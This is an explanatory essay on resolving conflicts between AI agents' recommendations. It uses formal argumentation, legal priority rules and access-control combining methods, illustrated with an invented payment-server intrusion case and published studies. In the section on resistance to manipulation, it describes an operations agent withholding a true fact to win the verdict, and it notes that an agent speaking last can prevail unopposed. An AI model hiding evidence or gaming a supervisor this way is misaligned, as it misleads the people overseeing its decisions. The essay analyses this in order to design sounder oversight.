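# Resolving conflicting recommendations from AI agents with priority orderings and argumentation

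## The problem of incompatible recommendations

Companies and public bodies increasingly give different jobs to different AI agents, which are programs that plan and act towards a goal with limited human direction. Each agent pursues its own goal, so two agents can recommend actions that the organisation cannot carry out together. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount.

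The supervising layer receives the agents' recommendations and decides what to do about them. It may be a program with fixed rules, a language model or a person on duty. A recommendation here is a proposed action and the reasons for it. IMDA describes a common design in which one supervising agent calls on specialised agents as tools, but a supervising layer can have less control over the agents than that. The agents may come from different vendors and answer to different departments, and the layer only needs to intercept their proposals before they change any equipment or accounts.

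Two bodies of theory can guide how the layer decides. Lawyers have long used priority orderings, which rank rules or authorities to determine which prevails when two conflict. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have developed formal methods of argumentation, which determine which claims survive all the objections to them, given the objections to those objections. Argumentation can first eliminate claims that rest on bad reasons, and a priority ordering can then settle any remaining dispute.

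### The server example

A small invented case will serve to compare the methods. A company's payment server is running at peak hour when an intrusion alarm goes off. Three agents watch over the server, and between them they hold four arguments:

- A, from the security agent: isolate the server from the network, because an intrusion alert fired.
- B, from the operations agent: keep the server in service, because it is peak hour.
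- C, from the diagnostics agent: the alert is no reason to isolate the server, because the sensor behind it has a reported fault.
- D, known to the operations agent: the reported fault no longer matters, because engineers repaired the sensor yesterday.

D helps the case for isolation, yet the agent that knows it wants the server to stay up.

### What the layer receives and what it may return

Mobile networks offer a simple model of the layer's inputs and outputs. In an Open RAN network, the operator can run control applications, called xApps, from several vendors on the same radio equipment. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, record each request as five items: the xApp that made it, the cell it targets, the parameter it would change, the size of the change and the time. Software then groups requests for the same cell, parameter and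 control cycle, and reports any conflict to a decision layer. The record doesn't include the xApp's reasons. The decision layer works from a forecast of the consequences, which is enough when a good forecast exists, but a layer that weighs arguments also needs the reasons for each request.

In the main example, one xApp requests 1 decibel more transmit power to help users with weak signals, and another requests 1 decibel less to save energy. The layer forecasts the signal strength in the next cycle, with an error margin of 3.36 decibels, and compares it with the operator's minimum of −95 dBm (values closer to zero are stronger). If the signal is now at −90 dBm, even the pessimistic forecast is above the minimum, and the layer grants both requests. At −95 dBm the forecast is inconclusive, so the layer delays the power cut and checks again in the next cycle. At −102 dBm it blocks the cut. If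 the forecast is still inconclusive when the delay limit is reached, the layer grants as much of the cut as the pessimistic forecast allows. At −92.5 dBm, that is 14% of the requested cut.

The layer may pick one action, combine parts of several or wait. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes an earlier design from the same group, which compares the expected benefit of intervening with its cost. In 30 simulated runs, it deferred 66.8% of conflicts, intervened in 19.8% and let the remaining 13.4% pass. It is unclear whether deferring so often was right. On the model's own scale, the net benefit per intervention was higher than under a policy of always intervening (0.132 against 0.034), but the average over all conflicts was slightly lower (0.027 against 0.034). The design caps deferral at two rounds, after which the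 layer has to act.

Delay also favors one of the recommendations. While the supervising layer waits for better information about the alarm, the payment server keeps running, as the operations agent recommended.

The remaining option is to refer the matter to a person. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, with refusal as the default when no supervisor is available. For the payment server, that default has the same bias as delay, because refusing to isolate the server means adopting B. People who receive many approval requests also tire of them and start approving them without careful review. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Dayos, a company in IMDA's case studies, lets an agent resolve about 60% of internal IT tickets alone, requires an engineer's approval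 for another 30%, and keeps agents away from the last 10%, which include security changes. Under a similar scheme, a person would decide about the payment server regardless of the arguments, and the layer would present the dispute in a form that person could use.

In *Rashomon Memory*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) treat such a handover as a valid result. In their prototype, several language-model agents interpret the same business records from different points of view and object to one another's interpretations. A formal procedure then selects one interpretation, combines several compatible ones, or reports the disagreement to the user along with each side's objections.

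### Conflicts of logic, resources and norms

The kind of conflict determines what the layer can sensibly return. A and B conflict logically because one recommends isolating the server and the other recommends against it, so no intermediate action satisfies both.

In a resource conflict, each action is possible alone, but both draw on the same limited resource. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) studies a power grid where one agent recommends discharging the batteries to save money and another recommends charging them as a reserve for emergencies. The layer that resolves the conflict has more options here, because it can approve part of a recommended action or let the agents take turns.

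Conflicts of norms concern what agents may or must do. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, list several that arise in large computer systems. One policy may oblige a manager to do what another forbids, or two policies may permit and forbid the same act. Two permissions can also be improper only in combination, as when the same manager may both sign cheques and approve payments. More facts will often not resolve these conflicts, because the facts are not in dispute. Someone has to decide which norm gives way. The server case would involve such a conflict if company policy required isolation after every alert and also forbade interruptions at peak hour.

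Many real disputes are of more than one kind, and some of the disagreement may come from missing information. Poudel and colleagues list partial information among the recurring causes of conflict, along with misaligned goals, fragmented authority and bad timing. C is an example, since the diagnostics agent objects to the alert only because it does not know about the repair. To correct that, the layer needs D rather than a ranking of security against service.

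### Why a vote or an average is not enough

Averaging and voting are quick and easy to explain, and they work well for some purposes. Combining readings from several sensors that measure the same quantity, for example, is usually more accurate than relying on any one of them. Both methods work less well for recommendations. In the grid study by Poudel and colleagues, one agent recommended discharging the batteries at 0.3375 megawatts and the other recommended charging them at the same rate. The average is zero, which would leave the batteries idle and neither save money nor build a reserve. When language-model agents negotiated the settings in 20 trials, they ended well away from that average, with a modest discharge and very little diesel generation. In one trial, a fixed procedure that gave more weight to flexible agents reached no agreement in ten rounds because the agent that recommended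 charging would not switch to discharging. The procedure then imposed its last weighted average.

Averaging also hides how a conflict was resolved. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car for which a safety agent proposes 500 milliseconds for checking sensor data and an efficiency agent demands a result within 30 milliseconds. A merged figure between the two would leave auditors no record of which concern prevailed or why. The paper's system keeps the objections and replies behind each decision, and independent evaluators scored its justifications at 4.32, compared with 3.07 for merging without formal argumentation.

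A vote counts the agents on each side but ignores their reasons. Suppose the three agents vote on whether to isolate the payment server. The security agent votes for isolation, the operations agent votes against it, and so does the diagnostics agent, which treats the alert as worthless. The count leaves out D, so the server stays up by two votes to one even though the deciding vote rests on a fault that engineers have already repaired.

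Voting on the reasons as well as the action does not solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains why with a court case. A defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. One of three judges finds that both conditions hold, another finds only that the contract forbade the action, and the third finds only that the defendant did it. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects liability. The court's combined findings contradict the law even though each judge applied it correctly. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox.

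The problem extends beyond majority rule. Dietrich and List proved that, for sufficiently rich sets of connected questions, only a dictatorship meets four modest conditions: the method accepts any consistent and complete individual judgements, returns a consistent and complete collective judgement, settles each question only from the opinions on that question, and respects unanimity. One way to avoid dictatorship is to drop the third condition and take the questions in a fixed order, with earlier answers constraining later ones. This restores consistency, but the fixed order is itself a priority ordering, and the result can depend on which question comes first.

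### Arguments, attacks and extensions

The formal methods keep the reasons for each recommendation. An argument is a claim together with the reasons for it, and one argument attacks another when it counts against it. The two main forms of attack are rebutting and undercutting. To rebut an argument is to argue for the opposite conclusion, as A and B do to each other. To undercut an argument is to argue that its reasons don't support its conclusion. C undercuts A because it gives a reason not to rely on the alert, but no reason for or against keeping the server up. D in turn undercuts C, since a fault report from before the repair no longer supports any conclusion about the sensor.

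Most practical reasons rest on defeasible rules, whose conclusions normally follow but can be overridden. Two examples are "after an intrusion alert, isolate the server" and "keep payment servers running at peak hour." A strict rule, such as "an isolated server cannot take payments," has no exceptions. This strict rule makes the two defeasible rules conflict when a payment server triggers an intrusion alert at peak hour.

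The basic idea for evaluating arguments that attack one another comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung ignored the content of the arguments and considered only which ones attack which, and he formalized the old principle that whoever has the last word wins.

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. An extension is a set of arguments that a given method accepts together, and the two most relevant kinds here are grounded and preferred. The grounded extension is built by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adding the arguments that the set defends until there are none left to add. There is always exactly one grounded extension, though it may be empty, and it is the cautious choice. A preferred extension is a maximal set that is free of internal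 conflict and defends all its members. There may be several preferred extensions, each representing a position that someone could consistently hold.

In the server example, A and B attack each other, C attacks A, and D attacks C. Nothing attacks D, so D enters the grounded extension. D defends A against C but not against B, and it does not defend B against A. The grounded extension is therefore {D}, and A and B are undecided, meaning that the method accepts neither. The preferred extensions are {A, D} and {B, D}, because A and B can each defend themselves by attacking the other. All the methods lead to the conclusion that the sensor works, but none yet determines what the supervising layer should do with the server.

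In a retrospective on Dung's paper, Baroni, Toni and Verheij (2020) discuss a medical dispute with almost the same structure but one extra attack. Guidelines favour one drug, a clinical trial favours another, and experts disagree about whether the trial had enough evidence. The experts' two arguments attack each other, so every argument in the dispute has an attacker. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and there are three preferred extensions instead of two.

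To resolve the conflict, the layer needs a priority ordering, a ranking of rules, arguments or agents that determines which prevails. The ordering is partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. An attack that still holds once priorities are considered is called a defeat. If A ranks above B, A's attack on B holds, B's attack on A fails, and the server is disconnected from the network. If B ranks above A, the server stays online.

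### Three tests for a method

A method should be sound, meaning that the recommendations it accepts are compatible with one another and with the strict rules, and that each rests on reasons that survive the objections. Consistency alone is not enough, because the rule "Always obey the security agent" never produces a contradiction but would take the payment server offline for every faulty sensor.

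A method should also resist manipulation. Suppose the operations agent withholds D. Nothing then attacks C, C eliminates A, and B has no attacker left. The grounded extension becomes {B, C} and the server stays up. The verdict was undecided when D was included, so the operations agent gets the outcome it wants by hiding a true fact. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé (2009), in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, construct a similar case with a chain of four arguments. They assume that each agent has a focal argument, the one it wants accepted, and they call a method strategy-proof if no agent can gain by hiding or inventing arguments. The grounded extension is not strategy-proof in general, but it is under certain restrictions on which arguments each agent holds.

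The third test is tractability, or whether the layer can still reach a verdict in time as the number of arguments grows. In Wadud and colleagues' simulated radio network, a control cycle lasts half a second. Four arguments about one server are easy to compute, but a formal method may add little at that size. Sadowski and Chudziak concede that with three agents, simple rules of thumb would often give the same answer. They expect the formal method to be more useful with more agents, where the attacks between arguments are harder to follow by eye, but there is also more to compute.

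## Turning recommendations into arguments and attacks

The formal methods start from a graph of arguments and attacks, but agents send free text or tool calls (structured requests to run a function, such as isolating a server). The server example gave the four arguments and the attacks between them. In practice, the supervising layer has to work these out from what the agents send, and a mistake at this stage carries through to the verdict even if the later reasoning is sound.

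### A fixed format for recommendations

The layer can avoid some mistakes by requiring every agent to fill in the same fields: the proposed action, the reasons, the source of each reason and the time. The time is easy to leave out, but in the server example, D undercuts C only because the repair came after the fault report. Without the times, the layer could not tell whether engineers had fixed the reported fault or the sensor had failed again after the repair.

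ArgRE, Cheng and colleagues' system for negotiating requirements for new software, stores each argument's identifier, type (proposal, critique or refinement), content and rationale, along with the agent that made it and that agent's area of concern. A language model fills in these fields from the negotiation log, and each argument links to the turn it came from.

When the inputs are already structured, software can build the arguments without a language model. Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, in *Applying Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks to Support Medical Decision Making* (2021), describe CONSULT, a system that helps stroke patients manage their health. It stores clinical guidelines and patient records as logical rules and facts, and uses templates to turn them into arguments. One template produces an argument for a treatment whenever the guideline offers that treatment for one of the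 patient's goals, such as lower blood pressure. For a 60-year-old who does not tolerate the usual drug, it produces an argument for the alternative, thiazide. A payment company could write a similar template under which any repair dated after a fault report attacks the arguments that rest on that report. However, templates take expert work and cover only the kinds of argument their writers anticipated.

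### Finding conflicts and giving them a direction

Next, the layer has to find the pairs of arguments that conflict. Four arguments make six pairs, or twelve if the layer checks each direction separately, and the number grows quickly as arguments are added. ArgRE therefore starts with a filter that takes little compute. It converts each requirement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares every pair, and keeps those whose similarity exceeds 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. A language model then labels each remaining pair as redundant, as competing for a limited resource, or as logically incompatible. ArgRE starts a negotiation for pairs with either of the last two labels.

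Such a filter can drop conflicts between texts that have little in common, such as "block all outbound traffic" and "send the nightly backup to the cloud." Checking recommendations in pairs also misses conflicts that appear only among three or more.

Each attack also needs a direction, because some attacks, like C's on A, run only one way. The agents can provide the direction by filing the attacks themselves, as they do in Sadowski and Chudziak's work. Each agent can then use knowledge of its own field that the others lack, but this relies on the agents to object honestly and competently. Sadowski and Chudziak call the reliability of the resulting graph their central open problem, because language models write the objections and the results depend on the prompts.

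Other designs use a simple proxy to decide which argument attacks which. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, extracted arguments from European Parliament debates and let each speech attack or support only earlier speeches. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, checked factual claims against retrieved passages that sometimes disagreed. A model scored each passage's credibility, and the more credible passage attacked the less credible one, with no attack if the scores tied.

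Both substitutes rule out cycles, because attacks only run from later to earlier or from more to less credible. Without cycles, the grounded extension leaves no argument undecided, but this can settle a dispute for no good reason. Suppose the layer applies the time rule to the server example, with C and D arriving last. If A arrives before B, only B attacks A, so the grounded extension is {B, D} and the server stays up. If B arrives first, the extension is {A, D} and the layer isolates the server.

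Credibility scores cause a different problem when they tie. If A and B have equal scores and D outscores C, the layer accepts both isolating the server and keeping it in service. Ties do less harm in fact-checking, where Han and colleagues pass all the passages to a language model for the final answer, but they make the method unsound for a layer that acts directly on the accepted set.

Agents may also disagree about whether an attack exists. Kökciyan and colleagues treat the reason for each attack as an argument that others can attack. If a second sensor had also raised the alarm, the security agent could concede that the first was faulty and still deny that this undermines A.

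### ArgRE from proposals to verdict

ArgRE carries out all of these steps. It takes a short description of a planned system and returns a list of requirements, with a record of how each one came about. Five agents represent safety, efficiency, energy use, trustworthiness (security and privacy) and responsibility (ethics and regulation), and an orchestrator schedules them. All of them ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Each agent first writes requirements alone. Where two requirements conflict, the agents negotiate for up to three rounds of proposals, objections and revisions. Three fixed patterns then turn the log into attacks:

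- A critique attacks the proposal that it rejects.
- A refinement attacks the earlier proposal by the same agent that it replaces.
- A refinement attacks the critique that it resolves.

In the self-driving car dispute, the safety agent asks for 500 milliseconds to check the sensors (a1), and the efficiency agent objects that the car has to plan its next move within 30 milliseconds (a2). The safety agent then proposes splitting the check into a fast path of at most 30 milliseconds, for 95% of cases, and a thorough path of up to 500 milliseconds for anomalies (a3). The efficiency agent wants the thorough path to run in the background, the fast path to succeed at least 99% of the time, and a fallback so that planning never stops (a4). The safety agent adopts all three conditions (a5), and the efficiency agent agrees (a6). This outcome is much better than a figure between 30 and 500 milliseconds,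 but the agents reached it by negotiating, before the formal method had computed anything.

Nothing attacks a5 or a6, so both enter the grounded extension, and a5 eliminates a3 and a4. Whether the original 500-millisecond proposal is accepted depends on an attack by a6 on a2. Cheng and colleagues include this attack, although it fits none of the three patterns, and label it semantic, or based on a language model. It eliminates a2, which leaves a1 with no surviving attackers, so the extension is {a1, a5, a6}. Without it, a2 survives because its only other attacker, a3, has been eliminated, and the extension is {a2, a5, a6}. The paper's text gives the extension as {a1, a5, a6}, but its diagram gives {a5, a6}.

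The return of a1 does no harm because a later stage of ArgRE merges it into a5 as an earlier version of the same requirement. If the arguments had been recommendations for action, a proposal that its author had replaced would again be among the actions to take.

The patterns also favor the agent that speaks last. Only a later critique or refinement can attack a refinement, so if no one answers the final refinement, the grounded extension always includes it, whether or not it deals with the objection. Suppose the operations agent has the last turn on the payment server and offers to "keep the server in service and watch it closely." If the parser labels this a refinement of B, the layer accepts it, because the security agent has no turn left to object.

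### What the formal method contributed

Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE on five projects: the self-driving car, a cash machine, a library system, an attendance register and a bookkeeping system. Over 30 runs, its requirements covered 84.7% of the applicable clauses in industry standards, compared with about 48% for two earlier multi-agent systems. But the same pipeline without formal argumentation covered 98.2%. The improvement over the earlier systems therefore came from the rest of the pipeline, and the formal step probably reduced coverage, although the 13.5-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the loss to stricter acceptance. When a refinement replaces a proposal, any clause that only the old version satisfied is no longer counted.

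The better argument for the formal step is that it leaves a record. Three people with no connection to the project rated ArgRE's justifications 4.32 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 3.07 for the alternative. They did not know which method was new, but they saw the argument graph and a summary of the negotiation for ArgRE, and only a list of requirements for the alternative. Almost any explanation should rate higher than none, so comparing the graph with a plain-language summary of the same negotiation would have been more informative. The sample was also small, at 21 matched requirements from three of the projects, and the raters agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

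The record also has gaps. On average, a reader could trace only 40.9% of accepted requirements back through every critique and refinement to the original proposal. The share was 71.9% for bookkeeping, which had the fewest attacks, and 19.0% for the self-driving car, where an auditor would need the record most. But the graph makes verdicts easy to correct. If an expert deletes an attack, ArgRE recomputes the verdict in under a second without repeating the negotiation.

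The formal method had little to resolve in these graphs and mostly dropped whatever an agent had criticized. The graphs contained about 20 arguments and 9 attacks on average. About 85% of the attacks were critiques of proposals, and only 6%, or roughly one for every two graphs, were refinements that answered a critique.

The three patterns work only within a single negotiation. To find conflicts between requirements from separate negotiations, ArgRE uses a language model to assess whether carrying out one would make the other infeasible or harder, and keeps the attack if the model's reported confidence is at least 0.85. This threshold is separate from the similarity filter's, which is also 0.85. ArgRE kept no such attacks in the main experiment, so every attack came from the patterns. Those attacks always run from a later statement to an earlier one, so the graphs had no cycles, and the grounded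 and preferred extensions coincided in every run, as Dung's theory guarantees. This result follows from the patterns, so a stronger language model would not have changed it.

When Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.50, ArgRE kept 18 such attacks for the self-driving car and 9 for bookkeeping. Cycles appeared, involving 32% of the car's arguments, and the grounded and preferred extensions began to differ. It is unclear whether this was an improvement, because the only manual check covered 20 pairs of arguments from the car project at the original threshold. That check found no false attacks among those the patterns had produced, but it doesn't show how many of the 18 new ones were real.

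In another experiment, agents from separate negotiations criticized each other's accepted proposals, which created cycles by design. For the car, the efficiency agent's fast path conflicted with the energy agent's power limit. The grounded extension left out both and flagged the gap for a person. The preferred extension, selected by ranking safety over efficiency and efficiency over energy, kept the fast path. Across the five projects, the grounded extension covered 78.3% of the standards and the preferred one covered 86.2%. The choice of method mattered here, but settling the conflict over the fast path still required a priority ordering.

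Han and colleagues also found that the formal step often excluded nothing. With ten retrieved passages per claim, the grounded extension kept every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the most exclusions, their method beat a model that judged the same evidence directly by 8.5 percentage points when the extension excluded something, and by 2.5 points when it did not. This is some evidence that formal argumentation helps when there is a real conflict, and that a layer could skip it otherwise.

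### How a wrong attack changes the verdict

The correct graph for the server example has four attacks, and some errors in it would change what happens to the server.

| Error by the layer | Grounded extension | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| None | {D} | Undecided |
| Misses D's attack on C | {B, C, D} | Stays up |
| Reverses D's attack on C | {B, C} | Stays up |
| Misses B's attack on A | {A, D} | Isolated |
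| Misses A's attack on B | {B, D} | Stays up |
| Misses both attacks between A and B | {A, B, D} | Contradictory orders |
| Misses C's attack on A | {D} | Undecided |

Missing D's attack on C has the same effect for the operations agent as hiding D, even though D is in the record and every agent has been honest. Reversing that attack is worse for an auditor, who would find that the layer had rejected a true report of the repair. A and B attack each other, so missing one of those attacks decides their dispute without anyone having set a priority. Missing C's attack on A is harmless only because D eliminates C anyway.

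### How accurately language models find attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested several models on 481 pairs of arguments from parliamentary debates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled 74% of the pairs as attack, support or neither, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 68% right. Human experts agreed with one another on only 76.6%, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. If a model had a 74% chance of correctly labelling each of the twelve ordered pairs in the server example, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole graph right about 3% of the time. Short statements about one server should be much easier to label than political speeches, and some errors are harmless, but even a modest error rate per pair compounds quickly over a whole graph.

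Attacks seem to be harder to find than support. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested Gemini 2.5 models on student essays. The different set-ups had F1 scores for attacks between 0.33 and 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both false attacks and missed ones lower the score. These figures are rough because only 42 of the 2,407 test pairs were attacks. Having the models debate every pair barely helped, correcting 249 labels but introducing 236 errors. Debating only the 14% of pairs on which the model was least confident worked better, correcting 84 labels and introducing 48 errors.

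Models also find arguments that are not there. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* by Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.2 was 91.9% accurate when it only had to classify arguments as for or against a thesis. On a different collection that also included sentences without arguments, accuracy was 78.0%, and the most common error across models was to read neutral text as an argument. In a supervising layer, this error could create attacks that no agent had made. Asking the question in four wordings and taking the majority answer raised accuracy by about 3 to 4 points on average. The models' estimates of their own certainty had limited reliability, which is a reason to distrust thresholds like ArgRE's 0.85.

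Using the probabilities that a model computes for each possible label may work better than plain prompting. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares the two approaches on debates. With plain prompting, 17.75% of the attacks the model found were between arguments by the same author, which usually indicates an error. Using the probabilities reduced this to 7.17%.

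Systems make more errors when they must also find the arguments in raw text. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that got 80.6% of the links right on short textbook arguments, counting only cases where it had found at least two of the right components. On student essays, its F1 score for links was 0.23 when it was given the individual claims and premises, and 0.004 when it had to locate them itself. The second figure exaggerates the problem because the scoring required an exact match with the annotators' text, but it is still a reason to use a fixed format in which agents state their reasons separately from the start. The graphs also varied considerably between runs, so the same dispute could receive a different verdict each time.

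Models nevertheless agree more when they judge pairs of arguments than when they judge a whole debate at once. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, asked six models to rank the arguments in a debate from strongest to weakest. The rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.31 to 0.34 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). When each model instead scored how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and a fixed formula computed the ranking from those scores, the correlation rose to 0.62. The ranking therefore depends less on which model the layer uses, though the models could still make the same mistakes.

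Most of these tests used models from 2025. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but they will not settle the cases on which human experts disagree. Because recomputing a small graph takes under a second, a layer can delete each attack that a language model found, one at a time, and test whether the verdict changes. For the payment server, a person would then need to review only the attacks whose deletion changes the verdict.

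## Setting the priority ordering with rules from law

Even a perfect graph doesn't settle the conflict between A and B, so someone has to write a priority ordering before the alarm goes off. Lawyers have the same problem when two valid laws require incompatible things. *A logical framework for modelling legal argument* (Prakken, 1993) describes three general rules they use, based on the rank, specificity and date of the conflicting laws.

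### Rank, specificity and date

*Lex superior* gives priority to the rule from the higher source. A lower body often gets its powers from a higher one, and it could remove the limits on those powers if its own rules prevailed. Article VI of the United States Constitution applies the principle by placing federal law above state law. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the Supreme Court ended a steamboat monopoly that New York had granted because it conflicted with a federal licence for coastal shipping.

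In a company, the law would rank above board policy, board policy above department rules, and department rules above any goal a vendor has built into its agent. A rule's rank depends on its source, not on which agent cites it. If the operations agent bases B on a board policy and the security agent bases A on its department's handbook, B prevails, even in a company that usually puts security first.

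*Lex specialis* gives priority to the more specific rule, the one that covers only some of the other rule's cases. Whoever wrote the narrower rule presumably had those cases in mind, and it would never have any effect if the general rule prevailed. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld a 1934 law that gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, although a general law of 1972 banned racial discrimination in federal employment. In an agent system, this principle protects exceptions, so "after an alert on a test server, do nothing" would prevail over "after an alert, isolate the server." It does not help with A and B, because A's rule covers every server with an alert and B's covers every payment server at peak hour, so neither rule's cases all fall within the other's.

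*Lex posterior* gives priority to the later rule. Lawmakers can change their minds, and the newest rule is the best evidence of what they want now. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), when countries sign two treaties on the same subject, the earlier treaty still applies only where it is compatible with the later one. For agents, the relevant date is when the rule took effect, not when the agent sent its recommendation. D's advantage over C does not come from *lex posterior*, because the repair is newer evidence about the sensor, not a newer rule.

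The layer does not have to rank every rule against every other. Prakken gives an imaginary example in which a prisoner faxes a request to a Dutch authority. The constitution lets everyone submit written requests, but a statute denies this right to prisoners. A lower court has held that only ordinary mail counts as written, and a higher court has held that a fax counts too. Prakken's method first ranks the two courts to settle whether the fax is a written request, then ranks the constitution above the statute to settle whether a prisoner may send one. No one has to decide whether court rulings rank above statutes. Similarly, the company can settle the dispute about the sensor separately from the one about the server, without ranking repair logs against uptime policy.

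### When the three rules disagree

The three rules can conflict. Brewka gives an example in *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* (1996). A lender holds a ship as security for a debt and wants to know whether her claim is "perfected", or valid against other creditors. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, possession is enough. Under the federal Ship Mortgage Act, she must file a financing statement, which she has not done. *Lex posterior* favors her because the Code is newer, but *lex superior* goes against her because the Act is federal.

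Brewka wrote the two laws, the two principles and the facts of the case as a logic program. The program derived nothing about the lender's claim, because the laws gave opposite answers and the principles ranked the laws in opposite orders. Brewka then added a second-order priority, a priority between the principles, that placed *lex superior* above *lex posterior* in this case. With this priority, the program derived that the Act outranks the Code, and therefore that the claim is not perfected.

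Lawyers widely agree that rank comes first. As Prakken describes legal practice, they turn to another principle only if rank gives no answer. They disagree about which principle comes next. Most legal scholars, in his account, put date before specificity, but some argue for the reverse, and one could also hold that neither comes first. In *Morton v. Mancari*, the more specific law prevailed even though it was 38 years older. Putting specificity before date seems safer for agent systems, because departments often update general rules and may not remember every exception that an update would cancel.

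Prakken also considers the view that date and specificity apply only to rules from the same authority or body of law, so that a newer rule on contracts would not override an older rule on accidents. He models this by leaving the two bodies of law unranked under *lex superior*, rather than ranking them as equal, so that the other principles don't apply between them. A company could treat its departments the same way, so that the operations department couldn't override the security handbook just by issuing a newer handbook of its own.

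Writing special rules for particular conflicts does not necessarily help. Prakken found two such rules in the Dutch Civil Code of the time. One gave priority to the rules on leases of business premises when a contract was partly such a lease, and the other did the same for employment contracts. The two provisions contradicted each other when a contract was both, such as when an innkeeper worked for a brewery and rented the inn from it. Each provision was itself a rule about contracts, so each also applied to the conflict between them and gave itself priority. Prakken left open how to resolve this. A company whose security handbook and operations handbook each state "in a conflict, this handbook prevails" would have the same problem.

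### Combining rules in access control

Computer systems that control access to files and networks constantly resolve conflicts between rules, usually with much simpler methods. XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, lets an administrator choose among several combining rules. Under deny-overrides, a single applicable "deny" outweighs any number of "permits". Permit-overrides does the opposite. Under first-applicable, the system reads the rules in order and stops at the first that applies, as many firewalls do. Only-one-applicable returns an error if more than one policy applies, which resembles an undecided verdict.

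These methods are fast and easy to predict, but they lose distinctions that the legal principles preserve. Deny-overrides cannot apply *lex specialis*. If a general rule denies outside access to all servers, a narrower rule cannot permit it for one of them unless someone rewrites the general rule. First-applicable allows exceptions if they are listed above the general rule. However, the list does not record why one rule is above another, and a broad new rule at the top silently disables any rule below it whose cases it covers.

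With recommendations, the verdict under deny-overrides can also depend on how someone phrases the request. If the request is "may the payment server accept traffic?", the security agent's denial prevails and the layer isolates the server. If it is "may the security agent isolate the payment server?", the operations agent's denial prevails and the server stays up. Deny-overrides works well for file access, where refusal is usually the safe choice. Here, both isolation and continued service could do serious harm, and the method provides no way to compare the two harms.

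### How sensible rules produce a cycle

Putting specificity before date sounds reasonable, but it can fail with only three rules. Suppose one department, and therefore a single source, has issued the following:

- X, from January: after an intrusion alert on a payment server, isolate it.
- Y, from March: after an intrusion alert, keep the server in full service while an engineer investigates.
- Z, from February: at peak hour, limit every server to half its normal traffic.

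All three rules apply to the payment server, and each conflicts with the other two. X is more specific than Y, so X beats Y even though Y is newer. Z is neither more nor less specific than X or Y, so the newer rule wins, which means Y beats Z and Z beats X. The ordering is a cycle, in which every rule loses to one of the others.

If each of these wins counts as a defeat, the grounded extension is empty, and so is the only preferred extension. A program that compares the rules two at a time would return an arbitrary answer, determined by which pair it compares first. If it starts with X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z, so the answer is Z. Starting with Y and Z gives X, and starting with Z and X gives Y.

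The cycle arises even though ranking by specificity alone or by date alone produces no cycles. A ranking is transitive if, whenever one item beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. *Preference Queries*, a paper on ranking the results of database searches, notes that applying one transitive ranking, and then another where the first does not order two items, may not produce a transitive ranking. The repairs either change what happens when two rules cannot be compared by specificity, or avoid having to settle that question.

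| Repair | Resulting order | Payment server | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put date before specificity | Y, then Z, then X | Full service | General updates cancel older exceptions |
| Use date only between equally specific rules | X above Y, with Z unranked | Open: isolation or half traffic | Many conflicts stay undecided |
| Count each rule's conditions, then use date | X, then Y, then Z | Isolation | The count can be arbitrary |
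| Have a person order the list | As written | As written | Someone must place every new rule |

Prakken's own method for combining principles uses date to rank two rules only if they are equally specific. If two rules are equal under one principle, the method moves on to the next, but if they are not comparable, it leaves them unranked. He proved that the combined ordering is always transitive. A considerable drawback is that *lex posterior* would seldom apply, because rules on different subjects are rarely comparable in specificity. On the payment server, X still prevails over Y, but someone has to choose between X and Z.

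Counting conditions makes every pair of rules comparable, which removes the cycle. X has two conditions (an alert and a payment server), while Y and Z have one each. But two minor conditions can outweigh a single important one, and an agent's owner could add conditions to a rule just to raise its rank.

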